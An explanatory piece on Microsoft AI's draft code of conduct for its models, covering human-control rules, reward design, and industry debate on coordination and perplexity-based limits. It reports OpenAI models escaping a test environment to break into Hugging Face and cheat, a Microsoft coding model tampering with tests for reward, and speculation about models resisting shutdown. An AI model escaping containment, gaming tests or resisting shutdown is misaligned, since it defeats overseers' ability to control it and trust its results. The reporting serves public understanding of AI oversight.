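On 14 September 2026, Microsoft opened a six-week public consultation on Microsoft AI's 37-page draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). Suleyman described the draft to Reuters as a constitution of sorts for future models. *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that the company had been working on it for five to six months.

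Microsoft linked the timing to recent hacking campaigns that used AI agents. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Microsoft publishes AI code of conduct* (2026), two OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment in July and broken into Hugging Face, a code-sharing site, to cheat on a cybersecurity test.

The Code ranks above the policies of operators (the organisations that build products on MAI models), and those policies rank above users' preferences. If a bank tells its assistant to discuss only banking, a customer cannot overrule that by asking for a poem. But if the bank tells the assistant to hide its actions from auditors, the model should refuse, because the Code forbids it.

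Hennis (2026), in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*, describes the main rules on human control. The examples in the second column show what each could mean for an agent that fixes software:

| Rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Never resist interruption, correction or shutdown | A programmer stops the agent halfway through a repair, and it stops |
| Do not hide actions from human auditors | The agent leaves a full record of the commands it ran |
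| Stop at an agreed point and do not restart without permission | After two hours the agent asks before continuing |
| Give no authority to text in files, web pages or other AI systems' messages by default | A file contains the words "send me the passwords", and the agent does not obey |
| Fail the task if success would seriously break the Code | The agent reports that it cannot fix the fault without switching off a security check |

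The draft also bans help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and with offensive cyber operations, according to *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026).

The last rule in the table addresses a problem Microsoft has already had. While learning to fix software, MAI-Thinking-1's coding specialist tampered with tests to earn its reward. Under the Code, that would count as a failure even if every test passed.

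Training a model to follow the rule is harder than writing the rule. Suppose a model gets 1 point for finishing a task, 0 for admitting failure and −1 if a checker catches it breaking the Code. If the checker catches 40 percent of violations, a model that can finish only by cheating averages 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points when it cheats. That is more than the 0 it gets for admitting failure, so training would encourage cheating. With a penalty of −9, cheating would score higher than admitting failure only if the checker caught fewer than one violation in ten. Microsoft therefore needs good checkers as well as heavy penalties, but one of the reward models it used for MAI-Thinking-1 gave fairly good scores to most replies that broke the safety rules.

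Microsoft was not using the draft Code for training in September. It planned to publish a revised version towards the end of 2026 and use that to guide development from 2027. It does not seem to have published the revision by early December, so outsiders could not yet tell what the consultation had changed. The Code could still shape a reasoning model built on MAI-Base-2, because Microsoft could apply the rules in post-training.

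The Code does not cover other companies' models that Microsoft uses or hosts. In June, OpenAI's models still powered most of Microsoft's AI features, so the Code would have applied to only a minority of those features. Hennis adds that the draft calls itself a "north star", not a guarantee of how models perform today, and is no substitute for safety or legal processes. The Code also addresses a different problem from Suleyman's pledge, because a model that accepts shutdown is easier to stop, but Microsoft still has to decide to stop it.

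Suleyman's dispute with Anthropic concerns the same stage of training. *Microsoft AI CEO criticises Anthropic over model 'rights'* (Daws, 2026) reports his warning that Anthropic risks alignment failures by training Claude to see itself as conscious. If he is right, a model that regards its own survival as important might resist the shutdown that the Code tells MAI models to accept. Researchers could test this by training two copies of a model that differ only in what they learn about themselves and comparing how often each tries to avoid shutdown.

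### The call for coordination

On the day the consultation opened, Suleyman also called on the leading laboratories to coordinate. He told *Microsoft AI chief* (Herrera, 2026) that this meant "disclosing how capable your models are to responsible third parties". Outsiders could then compare models before release and might notice a dangerous ability that a developer had missed or played down.

Two days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published a plan to slow AI development. He committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access so they could check its safety practices and report incidents. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards that would limit the rate of unchecked progress. Altman and Musk quickly backed the appeal to slow down.

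Suleyman's call was more general. He declined to say whether Microsoft was involved in any forthcoming safety pact. He told Herrera that laboratories had discussed embedded evaluators for years but still had to find a neutral third party, define its work, set a starting date and settle the details with regulators. These are real obstacles, but Microsoft could remove some of them for its own models, without OpenAI's or Google's agreement, by choosing an evaluator and publishing the terms.

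An agreement to slow down is harder, because competitors who jointly restrict their output may break US antitrust law. Executives had suggested they would need the government's consent. Herrera reports that President Trump called the doomsday scenarios exaggerated and dismissed the executives' concerns that weekend.

### A limit tied to perplexity

OpenAI proposed a possible measure for such an agreement in November, when Pachocki argued for comparing base models by perplexity. He hoped this would become a scientific basis for "future pacing efforts", or agreements on how fast to advance. Altman said he hoped the field would agree on "common limits".

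Under such a limit, developers might agree not to train a base model that scored better than a set level until they had met a safety standard. A cap on computation would be simpler, but developers could get around it by using more efficient methods, like those Microsoft introduced for MAI-Base-2. An employee of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, made this argument for using perplexity in a personal comment that Mowshowitz quoted.

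Perplexity also has weaknesses as a limit. It doesn't measure gains from post-training, and scores from different companies are hard to compare. A developer could also stay within the limit by training on less text similar to the test. If the test contained only code, a model could score poorly on it and still be dangerously good at biology. Regulators or evaluators would therefore have to test for particular abilities as well. Anthropic has said it prefers that approach, though Mowshowitz complains that the company has not proposed a specific alternative to perplexity.

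Suleyman responded by publishing MAI-Base-2's score of 0.819 but did not accept a cap on training. Disclosing one score commits Microsoft to very little. Mowshowitz argues that outsiders first need to see the trend across a company's successive models. That would require Microsoft to publish MAI-Base-1's score on the same test and keep reporting scores for new models.

Microsoft might even benefit from a cap. If developers agreed to go no lower than 0.80 on OpenAI's test, Microsoft could still improve its base model slightly, while OpenAI's newest models already score below that. Microsoft could then catch up while the leaders waited. A strict limit would become a burden later, since Suleyman expects training runs to use 1,000 times today's computation.

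### Does another strong laboratory make AI safer?

Goldman and Kahn described Microsoft as joining the race for superintelligence, which Suleyman disputes. Critics can reasonably say that Microsoft is still racing, whatever it calls the effort. For example, if the leading laboratory were six months ahead, it could spend three months testing a model for safety and still release first. If Microsoft cut that lead to two months, the laboratory would lose its place by running the same tests. Suleyman acknowledges this pressure in his essay as a "collective action problem", in which developers of less safe models may be able to move faster.

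Microsoft may have little effect on the race while it deliberately stays behind, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already put pressure on one another. The harm would be clearer if those companies shortened their safety tests in response to Microsoft's releases, or if Microsoft weakened its Code to catch up.

Suleyman can answer that a laboratory has to train strong models to influence how others build them. Some problems, such as an agent that cheats only on long and difficult tasks, may not appear in weak models. By selling a capable model that reliably accepts shutdown, a company would also show rivals that they can keep their models under control without losing customers. But Microsoft already has some influence because it invests in OpenAI and Anthropic and supplies them with computing power, and outside evaluators such as METR contribute to safety without training frontier models.

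The best evidence for Suleyman's view would be a decision that put Microsoft at a disadvantage, such as delaying a competitive model because it had failed a safety test. His case would also be stronger if other developers adopted rules from the Code, or if independent tests found that MAI models resisted shutdown less often than equally capable rivals. Tests of weaker models would prove less, because those models may comply only because they are unable to do anything else.
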